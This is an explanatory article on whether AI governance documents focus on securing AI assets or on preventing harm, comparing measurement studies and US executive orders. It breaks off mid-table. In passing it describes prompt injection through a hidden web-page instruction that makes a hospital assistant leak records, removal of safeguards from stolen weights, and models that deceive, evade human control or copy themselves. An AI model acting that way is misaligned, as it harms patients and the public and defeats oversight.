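# Protecting AI assets and preventing harm: how AI governance documents divide their attention

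## What is the difference between protecting AI assets and preventing harm?

Governments and companies have written many rules and plans for artificial intelligence (AI), including national strategies, executive orders, statutes, and safety frameworks, in which developers publish what they will do when their models reach dangerous abilities. These documents protect valuable assets, such as models, data, trade secrets and computer chips, from theft and from rivals. They also protect people from harm that AI may cause.

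Asset security means measures that protect AI weights, code, data, trade secrets or chips from theft, copying or rivals. Harm prevention means measures that keep AI systems, or people using them, from harming third parties. A third party is anyone harmed who is neither the developer nor the owner of the AI asset. Examples include a hospital patient harmed when criminals use AI to shut down the hospital's computers, and a chatbot user harmed by following its dangerous medical advice.

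### What a thief would take

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that it can do many kinds of task, from writing code to summarising a contract. The model is a network of simple processing nodes, and a weight is a number that records the strength of a connection between nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train the network. They feed it enormous quantities of text, pictures and other examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The main training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The finished weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

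Producing those numbers costs far more than copying them. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same assessment. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda from the research institute RAND, the security firm Irregular and others, puts the cost of the research and development behind model weights in the billions, and calls the weights priority targets for foreign intelligence services. The weights are stored as a computer file, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage calculates in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a model with a trillion weights would take up a few terabytes, which fits on a hard drive from an ordinary shop. A thief would still need a lot of chips to run a large model, but would avoid the cost of the research and training.

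AI assets also include training data and algorithmic secrets. Training data is the material a model learns from. Much of it comes from the open internet, though developers filter and sort it using their own methods, and some of it is proprietary. Algorithmic secrets are better ways to train a model or to get better answers from an existing one. Brundage thinks these are much harder to guard than weights. An employee can remember an algorithmic secret and pass it on in a sentence or two, and people often move between AI companies. Weights are large files, and almost nobody, including researchers, needs direct access to them, so a company can strictly limit what leaves the data centre.

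A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, the rival trains another model on the original's outputs, which requires only sending the original model many questions and saving the answers. Governments add another barrier with export controls, which require a licence to send goods, software or know-how abroad.

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download, so there are no weights to steal. These models can still cause harm, and in some ways the risk is greater because the developer cannot recall them, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what users do with them.

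### Alignment and safeguards

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend, but this leaves open whose aims count. Gekker and colleagues point out that people use the word both for alignment with a particular user and for alignment with the values of society. The two conflict when a user wants to do something terrible, such as poison someone, because a model that helps is aligned with the user but not with society's values.

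Alignment is only part of harm prevention, and developers also add safeguards against misuse. Some are built into the model's weights through further training after the main run, which teaches the model to refuse requests such as help with a weapon. Others are separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

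### The trouble with the word "security"

Searching a document for the word "security" will greatly overstate how much of it concerns asset security, because the word is used for many other things. According to Gekker and colleagues, "AI security" ten years ago mostly meant the study of inputs that fool a machine-learning system, such as an altered picture that an image classifier mislabels. It now covers guarding weights, testing whether models make cyberattacks easier, using AI for cyber defence and containing AI agents that misbehave. Some writers extend it to a nation's entire security strategy. Brundage admits that he sometimes uses "security" for preventing misuse as well.

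A single short document can include several of these senses. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, takes up about three pages in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order commits the United States to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, which means guarding models and the know-how behind them. It also promises a cybersecurity effort for national security and "our global AI dominance", where the aim is to protect the nation and its lead. Finally, it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, to protect ordinary institutions from attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging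 means of attack.

Researchers have tried to clarify the difference by contrasting security with safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two by intent, with safety dealing with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. The paper compares them to problems in sending a message. Random noise may garble the text, and a checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal the error. But an attacker who rewrites the message can also recompute the checksum, so the sender needs cryptography and a secret key to protect against deliberate changes. Engineers have good reason to keep the two problems separate because they require different tools and different experts.

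*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* takes another route.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that a threat is one type of hazard, and that a safety assessment can therefore often include the security analysis when harm is the main concern.

Neither scheme shows whom a rule is meant to protect. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, stealing a model and tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code are both security problems because both are deliberate. But the theft may hurt only the model's owner, while the malicious code hurts people whose computers it infects.

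### The two-question test

Provisions are easier to sort by what they protect and whose loss is the stated reason than by the word "security". A provision may protect either an AI asset or people and their systems. The stated loss may be either the owner's or the nation's, or that of third parties. Together, these two distinctions make a table with four cells. Two of the examples in it come from the executive order. Another comes from *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities.

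| | Reason: the owner's or nation's advantage | Reason: harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Protects an AI asset** | Executive Order 14409 commits the US to protecting intellectual property from theft by adversaries | Anthropic works to block distillation because copies may lack safeguards against bioweapons development |
| **Protects people and their systems** | The same order promises a cybersecurity effort that will enhance American dominance in AI | Developers add safeguards to new models in case these help novices make biological or chemical weapons |

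Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a frontier model. The developer still has its copy, but it may lose revenue if a competitor can sell much the same service without having paid for the research. The developer's country may also lose some of its lead in AI. Both losses belong in the top left cell.

Injury to third parties belongs in the top right, and it takes a few more steps to occur. A thief who takes only the weights does not get the filters that surrounded the model. The weights still contain the refusals the developer trained into them, but further training can weaken or remove these. The thief can then run the model on private machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use or cut off access. This puts the thief in much the same position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what the thief does next. A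 state that wants a commercial product might keep the safeguards or build new ones, but a state that wants a tool for cyberattacks has a strong reason to remove them.

A rule that developers must guard their weights could therefore go in either of the top cells. The rule goes on the left if the legislature adds "to preserve the nation's technological lead", and on the right if it adds "to prevent the use of stolen models in attacks on the public".

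Two real documents on distillation differ in this way. Anthropic wants to stop it because it gives competitors powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost, and helps foreign laboratories close a gap that export controls are meant to preserve. Anthropic also warns that the copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks, so its post belongs in both top cells. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a policy think tank, also calls for action against unauthorised distillation, but the losses described in its summary are to American technological advantage, the commercial incentive to invest in frontier AI and the effectiveness of export controls. Based on those reasons, it belongs only in the top left cell.

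The test has weak points. Anthropic files the bioweapons danger under "national security risks", and a reader who sorted by that label would put it on the left. Sorting by the injury described is safer. Even then, the test relies on stated reasons, and a company with a commercial interest in stopping copyists may prefer to talk about bioweapons.

Some clauses, such as the passage on rural hospitals and community banks, state no reason. Someone who reads that passage alone will think of patients and depositors and put it in the bottom right cell, but someone who also considers the order's opening section, which discusses national security and AI dominance, might choose the bottom left. Anyone counting clauses has to set a rule for such cases in advance.

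Sometimes the reason is secret. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for anyone who was not a US national. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government has not published the order, and Anthropic reports only that the order cites "national security authorities". That phrase could refer to fear of losing a lead or fear of cyberattacks on the public, so outsiders cannot place the order in the table.

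### Attention, legal force and effect

Even a perfect sorting of clauses would measure only how much of a text goes to each aim, not the legal force of the clauses. Executive Order 14409 has a fairly long section on frontier models, but the framework it sets up for developers is voluntary, and the section expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licensing requirement. A much shorter section directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under criminal statutes that already bind everybody. Under its own terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Company safety frameworks raise the same difficulty. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, but risk management in the industry remained largely voluntary.

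Effect in the world is different again, and model weights are a good illustration. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

A 2025 paper scored companies on promises they had made to the US government. They scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 22.9%, even though policy texts such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and an earlier US executive order emphasize it. The low figure may overstate the neglect, because the scores depend on what companies disclose, and fully describing their defences would help attackers.

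Later evidence is consistent with this. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), a report published in December found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sufficient protection against sophisticated state-backed attackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites the original *Financial Times* story, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of the five security levels on RAND's scale, which runs from amateur attackers (SL1) to the most capable states (SL5). Anthropic disputes the assessments and says RAND made them without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report that August, Anthropic had described state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws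 as outside the scope of its current safeguards.

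## How can a document's attention be measured, and what do the counts show?

The two-question test requires someone to read and sort each provision, so researchers who want to compare hundreds of documents mostly use faster methods. They count words, tag documents by hand, score them against a list of risks, or use software to compare the text with written definitions. The results lead to different conclusions, largely because the methods count different things in different sets of documents.

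### Counting words

The simplest method is to count how often a word appears. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) refines this by giving a word a high score when it is common in one document and rare in the others. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) applied TF-IDF to 91 policies on five subjects: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and "safety and security". To find the words that set each subject apart, it took each word's average score in the policies on that subject and subtracted its average score in the rest.

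The terms that best distinguished the national security policies were "country", "export", "circuit", "control" and "export control". "Security" was instead one of the top five terms for the safety group, along with "risk", "vulnerability", "organization" and "incident", and it appeared in 90% of that group's policies. This is partly because the researchers put cybersecurity policies in the safety group. A search for "security" would find nearly all the safety policies but might miss an export rule that mentions only circuits.

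Word counts also don't show how a word is used. Executive Order 14409 mentions mandatory licensing only to rule it out, but a count would add that mention to the total for licensing.

### Coding by hand

People can read documents and code them by meaning. The largest hand-coded collection of AI policies is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024), an annotator reads each document in full and decides which of 77 codes apply to it. The codes cover risks, harms, policy tools, incentives to comply and economic sectors. A second annotator then reviews the document and discusses any disagreements with the first.

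To test reliability, two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but for individual codes it ranged from 0.43 to 1. Some concepts are evidently much harder to recognise than others, even for trained readers with a codebook.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* reports the results of this coding for 147 AI-related laws that the US Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. The most common risk code was security, followed by reliability and then safety. On its face, this supports the claim that lawmakers put security first.

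Counts of the security and safety codes can mislead, because some of the provisions they include neither protect AI assets nor prevent harm. One provision coded as security orders the Defense Department to evaluate cybersecurity products for its mobile devices, which protects neither model weights nor AI chips. The safety code covers a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI, which is harm prevention, but it also covers efforts to make sure that military systems can operate autonomously without GPS. More of the laws used tools such as government support for AI or meetings between agencies and companies than addressed any risk or harm. Much of what Congress enacted therefore promoted or studied AI rather than securing assets or preventing harm.

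AGORA's rules about what to include also affect any count based on it. Most of the 147 laws come from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a huge annual US military law that is mostly unrelated to AI. AGORA stores each AI-related part of the act as a separate document, so one defence act can add many entries, while a long law devoted to AI may add only one.

AGORA also leaves out general laws that predate modern machine learning. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 is not in the archive, though guidance that applied the act to discriminatory AI would be. The same rule excludes old laws on trade secrets and defective products, so the archive understates the protection of both assets and people, and nobody has worked out which it understates more.

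Another rule is that annotators consider only the operative text, meaning the parts that order, allow or fund something. That makes sense for a study of what laws require, but it matters a great deal for the two-question test. The second question depends on legislators' explanations of whose loss worries them, which are often in a preamble or a list of findings.

### Scoring documents against a list of risks

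Hand coding is slow, so the AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked with CSET to have a language model rate AGORA's documents. The pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), used MIT's list of 24 AI risks, which runs from discrimination to environmental harm. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate more than 950 documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's update, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), extended the work to more than 1,000 documents.

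The model gives each document a score from 1 to 3 for each risk. A 1 means that the document does not mention the risk. A 2 means that it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures against it. A 3, or "good coverage", means that it sets out clear measures or procedures, typically in at least a paragraph.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current results, more documents cover "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" than any other risk. Governance failure, unreliable or incapable AI, loss of privacy and lack of transparency come next. The least covered risks are AI welfare and rights, risks from many AI systems interacting, devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power and environmental harm.

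MIT warns that most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal, so the rankings do not represent the world. It also warns that the model tends to report coverage that isn't there when a document uses the language of governance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier page, *AI Governance Map*, says that the model identifies "governance failure" too poorly for that category's high rank to be reliable. A systematic validation study was still under way when the Initiative published results from a March 2026 snapshot. The model had been tested on only six documents, which is a weak test for scoring a thousand.

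*Unmitigated?* (2026) applied the same 24 risks to documents from the world's largest companies and checked the labels more closely. The model labelled single passages, and a human reviewer compared its labels with the quoted evidence and the original documents. Labels on passages are easier to check because a reader can see which words led to each one.

The most detailed published numbers for governments come from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They took the ratings for 684 US federal documents, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. These are some of their counts:

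| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Unreliable or incapable AI | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
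| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |

Nearly half of the documents mention security vulnerabilities, but most of those mentions are brief. Only slightly more documents discuss security in detail than discuss unreliable AI or lack of transparency in detail. A document that mentions cyberattacks or weapons is about twice as likely to discuss the subject in detail as one that mentions security vulnerabilities.

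The last row, the closest in the list to alignment, covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of people. Only 38 documents mention such systems, and only ten of those discuss them much. This is good evidence that US federal documents rarely discuss misaligned AI, but the top row doesn't show whether asset security received that attention instead.

### Why the top category is not asset protection

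Hung and colleagues give a definition of "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". It covers weaknesses in AI systems, the tools for building them and hardware that lead to unauthorised access, data and privacy breaches, or manipulation that makes a system unsafe.

Suppose one attacker copies a company's model weights. Another hides instructions in a web page so that a hospital's AI assistant leaks patient records, and a third alters a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. All three attacks fit the definition, but the first harms the company, while the others harm patients and road users. A law against all three would get one score, and a reader could not tell from it which victims the legislature meant to protect.

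The category also leaves out some asset security. MIT's definition of privacy risk includes the loss of confidential intellectual property, so a rule about leaked trade secrets could be classified under privacy instead. Export controls on chips don't fit naturally anywhere on the list, because it covers dangers that AI creates, and a foreign rival catching up is not one of them. The nearest entry is "competitive dynamics", which treats the race itself as the danger because developers and states may release unsafe systems in their hurry. A rater that over-attributes coverage might therefore give the same score to a document that urges the country to win the race and one that warns against racing.

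The 332 documents therefore probably include many that have little to do with theft, and the count leaves out some measures meant mainly to keep technology from rivals.

### Comparing texts with definitions

A fourth method uses embeddings and needs neither matching words nor a yes-or-no judgement about each risk. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words. For example, "The firm may not ship processors abroad" should get a list similar to that of "no chip exports without a licence".

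Each list works like a set of coordinates and defines an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but these examples use two. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / 25, or 0.96, so the arrows point in nearly the same direction. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0 because the arrows are at right angles.

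Carvão and colleagues built their main measure this way. They interviewed 24 experts, most of them American, and chose 91 model policies, including 20 in the safety group and 19 in the national security group. The set is mostly American, with four policies from the European Union, one from the United Kingdom and one international standard.

They then wrote a rubric for each of the five subjects, with 31 lines in total. Testing makes up 25% of the safety score, and incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight make up 15% each. Whistleblower protection, outside audits and protection from physical or personal injury make up 10% each. The national security score combines military uses of AI, critical infrastructure, export controls, foreign influence and espionage, cyber defence, and coordination between agencies and allies.

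The software cut the 91 policies into 1,854 chunks of 200 words, each overlapping the next by 50. It made an embedding for every chunk and for the definition of every rubric line, then calculated the similarity between each chunk and each definition. For each policy, it kept only the highest-scoring chunk for each rubric line. The policy's score for the subject was the weighted average of those scores, multiplied by 100.

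The result that seems to support the claimed imbalance comes from the 20 policies that the researchers classified as safety policies. These averaged 54.7 on national security and 53.3 on safety, so they matched the national security rubric slightly more closely than the safety rubric. Averages calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix are slightly different, at 54.6 and 52.7. The table below uses the appendix scores.

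| Text | National security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 safety policies, average | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Seven excerpts from the US AI Action Plan, average | 56.1 | 47.9 |
| The other 13 safety policies, average | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| AI subtitle of the 2026 NDAA | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| EU AI Act | 51.6 | 58.1 |
| US export controls on AI model weights | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Sherman Act | 40.7 | 36.5 |

As expected, the defence act scores higher on national security and the EU AI Act, a general law on AI, scores higher on safety. The body of the paper gives the EU AI Act higher scores than the appendix does, 61.41 on safety and 52.89 on national security, but the published scores for the act's seven safety lines give 58.08, which matches the appendix.

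The average for the safety group is much less reliable. Seven of its 20 entries are short excerpts from a single document, the US government's AI Action Plan, and without them the group leans towards safety instead of national security. One of the seven, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", scored 58.0 on national security and 46.8 on safety, and its title sounds far more like asset security than safety. Filing a few excerpts differently would have reversed the result.

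A gap of one or two points is also small for this instrument. The Sherman Act, an antitrust law from 1890, scored 40.7 on national security, so a text with no connection to a topic can evidently score about 40. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that embedding models can squeeze scores into a narrow range, and most of theirs fall between 40 and 65. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, appears in two of the groups, with a safety score of 55.3 in one and 43.9 in the other. The researchers may have used different parts of the law, but that 11.4-point difference is still several times larger than the gap between the two averages.

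Keeping only the best chunk also means the scores show whether a subject appears somewhere in a text, but not how much of the text it takes up. A thousand-page law with one passage that closely matches the definition of export controls can score as high on that line as a law about nothing else. Longer documents have more chunks, and so more chances of a good match. The scores also do not distinguish a provision that imposes a duty from one that grants an exemption.

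Narrow rules have the opposite problem. A subject's score averages several lines, so a document with a single purpose scores low on most of them. The US export controls on model weights are among the clearest cases of asset security, yet they scored only 43.6 on national security and slightly more on safety. Since the instrument gave them low scores on both subjects, it is not detecting asset security.

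### When the raters disagree

Carvão and colleagues next tried their instrument on 883 AGORA documents from US federal, state and local governments. They labelled each document with the subject on which it scored highest, and had two commercial language models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, do the same. The three methods gave broadly similar counts of documents on antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy. They differed mainly on which documents belonged under safety and which under national security.

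The researchers trace this to cybersecurity, which appears in both rubrics. The national security rubric covers attacks by foreign states and the defence of critical infrastructure, while the safety rubric covers testing, audits and incident reports. Many documents discuss cybersecurity without naming an attacker, so they match both. For example, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act calls for both coordination between agencies and incident reports from civil society.

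The paper treats the overlap as a real feature of policy, and some of it must be, because securing a power grid protects both the nation and the people who need electricity. But the researchers also included cybersecurity in both definitions, which guarantees some overlap whatever the documents contain.

The team also asked six commercial models to score individual laws on a scale where 0 means "not addressed", and got a very different picture. The models gave SB 53 between 50 and 79 on safety and between 0 and 12.5 on national security, while the embedding method gave it 55.3 and 50.9. Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models flatten a policy by concentrating on its main theme. That may be right, but the low scores could equally mean that SB 53 has little to do with national security as the rubric defines it, and that most of its 50.9 comes from the embedding method's high floor.

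Scores also varied among the commercial models. All six scored the AI part of the defence act higher on national security than on safety, but its safety score ranged from 19 to 55. Switching models can therefore change a score by more than the largest gap between averages in the study.

### A count that points the other way

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 well-known instruments on 29 risks each, for 609 scores in all. The instruments include the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration (an international statement on AI safety) and several companies' safety frameworks. An instrument scores 0 if it does not address a risk, 1 if it mentions the risk without operative provisions, 2 if it contains specific provisions or recommended practices, and 3 if it also includes enforcement, such as audits or penalties.

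The average score was 0.64 out of 3. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the combined scores were 0 and 2% were 3. "Alignment and control" had the highest average at 1.04, followed by "governance and institutional" risks at 0.85 and "security and conflict" at 0.73. Economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30.

Alignment, which belongs to harm prevention, scored higher than security, which runs against the claimed imbalance. This is weak evidence, though, because the scores are one person's judgements, with no second coder to test agreement. Franklin publishes the scores with excerpts and reasons, so others can check them. "Security and conflict" is also not the same as asset security, because the category can cover weapons and war as well as theft. The lead is also modest in absolute terms, since an average of 1.04 is barely more than a mention. Monitoring for deceptive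 alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, is among 11 risks with almost no coverage in any of the 21 instruments.

Alignment ranks near the bottom of the federal counts but at the top of Franklin's matrix, and the choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. Franklin chose instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and company frameworks scored highest on alignment. The federal set includes every AI-related section that AGORA took from the defence acts, and few of those sections deal with frontier models. Depending on which documents are counted, the results could support the claim that governance neglects alignment or the claim that it puts alignment first.

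### Which claims the counts can bear

The federal counts support the claim that US documents seldom discuss AI systems with goals of their own. The gap between 38 documents and 332 is too wide for even considerable rating error to close. The counts also support, less firmly, the claim that security weaknesses in AI systems are the most frequently mentioned risk. The hand-coded laws show that Congress has legislated on AI largely through defence acts. The embedding study shows that policies on safety and on national security use much of the same language, especially about cybersecurity.

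These studies do not show whether AI policy as a whole gives more attention to asset security or to harm prevention. None of them separates asset security, as this reference defines it, from the security of people and their systems. The government data are mostly American, so they also provide little information about other countries.

To settle the matter, a study would have to code individual provisions, because one law often protects both assets and people. Coders would apply the two-question test to each provision, recording which kind of asset it protects and allowing several answers about whose loss is the reason for protecting it. They would need separate codes for "no reason given", "reason secret", and provisions that only fund or promote AI. They would have to read preambles and findings as well as operative text, and follow a fixed rule for when a reason stated at the start of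 a document applies to a later clause.

They would also need to record the length of each provision, whether it binds anyone and who enforces it. The sample would have to include general laws on trade secrets, computer crime and product liability. Two people should code the same provisions independently. Any language model that took over the coding would have to match their answers on provisions that were not used to set it up. AGORA already holds the full text of its documents, with the defence acts divided into sections, so much of the collecting is done for the United States.

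## What do US presidential orders and plans put first?

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can use powers that Congress has already granted, but it cannot make new law for private companies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. Since 2023 the White House has issued five main documents on AI: two executive orders, a national security memorandum, an action plan and a set of recommendations to Congress. None of them puts guarding AI models first. Much of the earliest, President Joe Biden's 2023 order, is about protecting people from harm. President Trump's documents focus on America's lead in AI and, since June 2026, on defending computers against attackers who use AI.

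### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14110) in October 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, compared with three for Executive Order 14409. It opens with a list of harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, job losses and risks to national security, but the list does not include theft of models.

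Model weights appear in section 4.2, which required the Secretary of Commerce to make certain companies report to the government. The reporting requirement applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

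These companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the weights, and what physical and digital defences protected them. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and explain what they had done about the problems. The order listed the subjects that mattered until official testing guidance was issued: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

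The order set no minimum standard for guarding weights, so a company with weak defences could comply by describing them accurately. It also did not require models to pass any test. The duties on discrimination and workers took a different form.

| Subject | Who had to act | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developers of dual-use models | Report who held the weights and how the company guarded them |
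| Testing | The same developers | Report red-team results and any fixes |
| Discrimination | Mainly the Justice, Labor and Housing departments | Coordinate civil rights enforcement and issue guidance on AI in hiring and tenant screening |
| Workers | Mainly the Labor Department | Study support for displaced workers and publish good practices for employers |

The sections on workers and civil rights are far longer than the half-sentence on protecting model weights. They cover prison management, mortgage lending, welfare payments and the pay of employees monitored by software. But they work mostly through reports, meetings and guidance, and they only "encourage" independent regulators to act. Section 4.2, which covers both weights and safety testing, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. This gave both stronger legal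 backing than most of the other provisions.

Some harm-prevention measures were also binding. Agencies that fund life-science research had to make funding conditional on researchers buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

The two-question test gives mixed results for this order. The stated reason for the reporting duties is to ensure a continuous supply of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. This covers both the nation's advantage and the safety of people who depend on the systems. A programme against the theft of AI-related intellectual property is easier to classify because its stated purpose is to help AI developers. But the same programme was also supposed to check AI systems for breaches of other people's intellectual property, which would protect writers and artists from the developers.

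Two other provisions covered AI assets because of the damage those assets could do. One ordered new rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computers to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The other ordered a public consultation on open-weight models, citing the danger that users would remove the models' safeguards, but did not restrict their release.

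The passages closest to alignment are the definition's reference to models that evade human control and the interim list's reference to models that copy themselves. Under both, developers were to look for and report misaligned behaviour.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. That ended the order's duties on testing, discrimination and workers, and also its duty to report on the security of model weights, which an administration could have kept if guarding weights were its top priority.

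### The national security memorandum of October 2024

Executive Order 14110 left military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate memorandum and specified what it should contain. Officials had 270 days to draft guidance for defence and intelligence agencies on adopting AI, including ways to manage risk when a use might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, in some circumstances, of foreigners. The memorandum also had to address adversaries who might use AI against the United States or its allies. These instructions did not mention spies stealing American models.

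The memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024 added a national policy of protecting American AI companies' intellectual property and infrastructure from foreign intelligence services. The stated reason was to maintain the country's lead. This policy belongs in the top left cell of the two-question table.

The same memorandum expanded safety testing. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for tests before and after release. The institute was supposed to test at least two frontier models for their ability to assist cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, and carry out malicious acts autonomously. The memorandum assigned protection from spies and testing for dangerous abilities to different agencies. The tests required companies' consent, and the memorandum's instructions bound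 only the government.

### The AI Action Plan and the National Policy Framework

The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its three parts cover accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in diplomacy and security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science programme says the plan contains nearly a hundred federal actions.

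The plan does include asset security. Its passage "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations" tells defence, intelligence and other officials to help AI developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees. But the plan also encourages companies to publish open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards, which would give them strategic value for the country. The aim is for American technology to win, which sometimes means protecting a model's weights and sometimes releasing them, so secrecy is unlikely to be the top priority.

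The same concern appears in the part of the plan closest to alignment, which recommends research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on methods for controlling models and making them robust. The plan's rationale is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, national security and other settings where lives are at stake. This rationale concerns both national advantage and potential harm to people.

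The plan also recommends screening synthetic DNA orders and testing frontier models for national security risks. It moves away from Executive Order 14110 on rights by telling officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks. A separate order that July kept federal agencies from using models that, in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), include "ideological biases or social agendas".

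The National Policy Framework of March 2026 deals with another threat, regulation by American states. It followed an order from the previous December, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opens by linking leadership in AI to national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". The White House describes that order as protecting American innovation from the cost of complying with many different state laws. The order directed officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws on AI but keep state protections for children. The resulting framework, a set of nonbinding recommendations to Congress, combines protections for children with a call to override state AI laws.

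Overriding state laws is hard to place in the two-question table. It protects AI companies from regulators rather than from theft or copying. It may also weaken harm prevention if the state laws would have protected people. Counting it as asset security because it benefits AI companies would exaggerate how much the federal government does about theft.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

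In June 2026 the second Trump administration issued an executive order that addressed the testing of frontier models, a subject it had mostly left alone. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, call the order its most comprehensive action on AI governance so far, and note that it followed growing attention to what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. The order gives the government at most 30 days of access to new models before release. An earlier draft would have given it 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

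The order is short enough to sort by hand. Section 1 states its purpose, and section 5 contains standard legal provisions. Sections 2 to 4 contain all the instructions to agencies, about 760 words in the text the White House posted. Those words divide as follows.

| Part of the order | Words | Share | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend national security and military computers | 80 | 11% | The government's systems |
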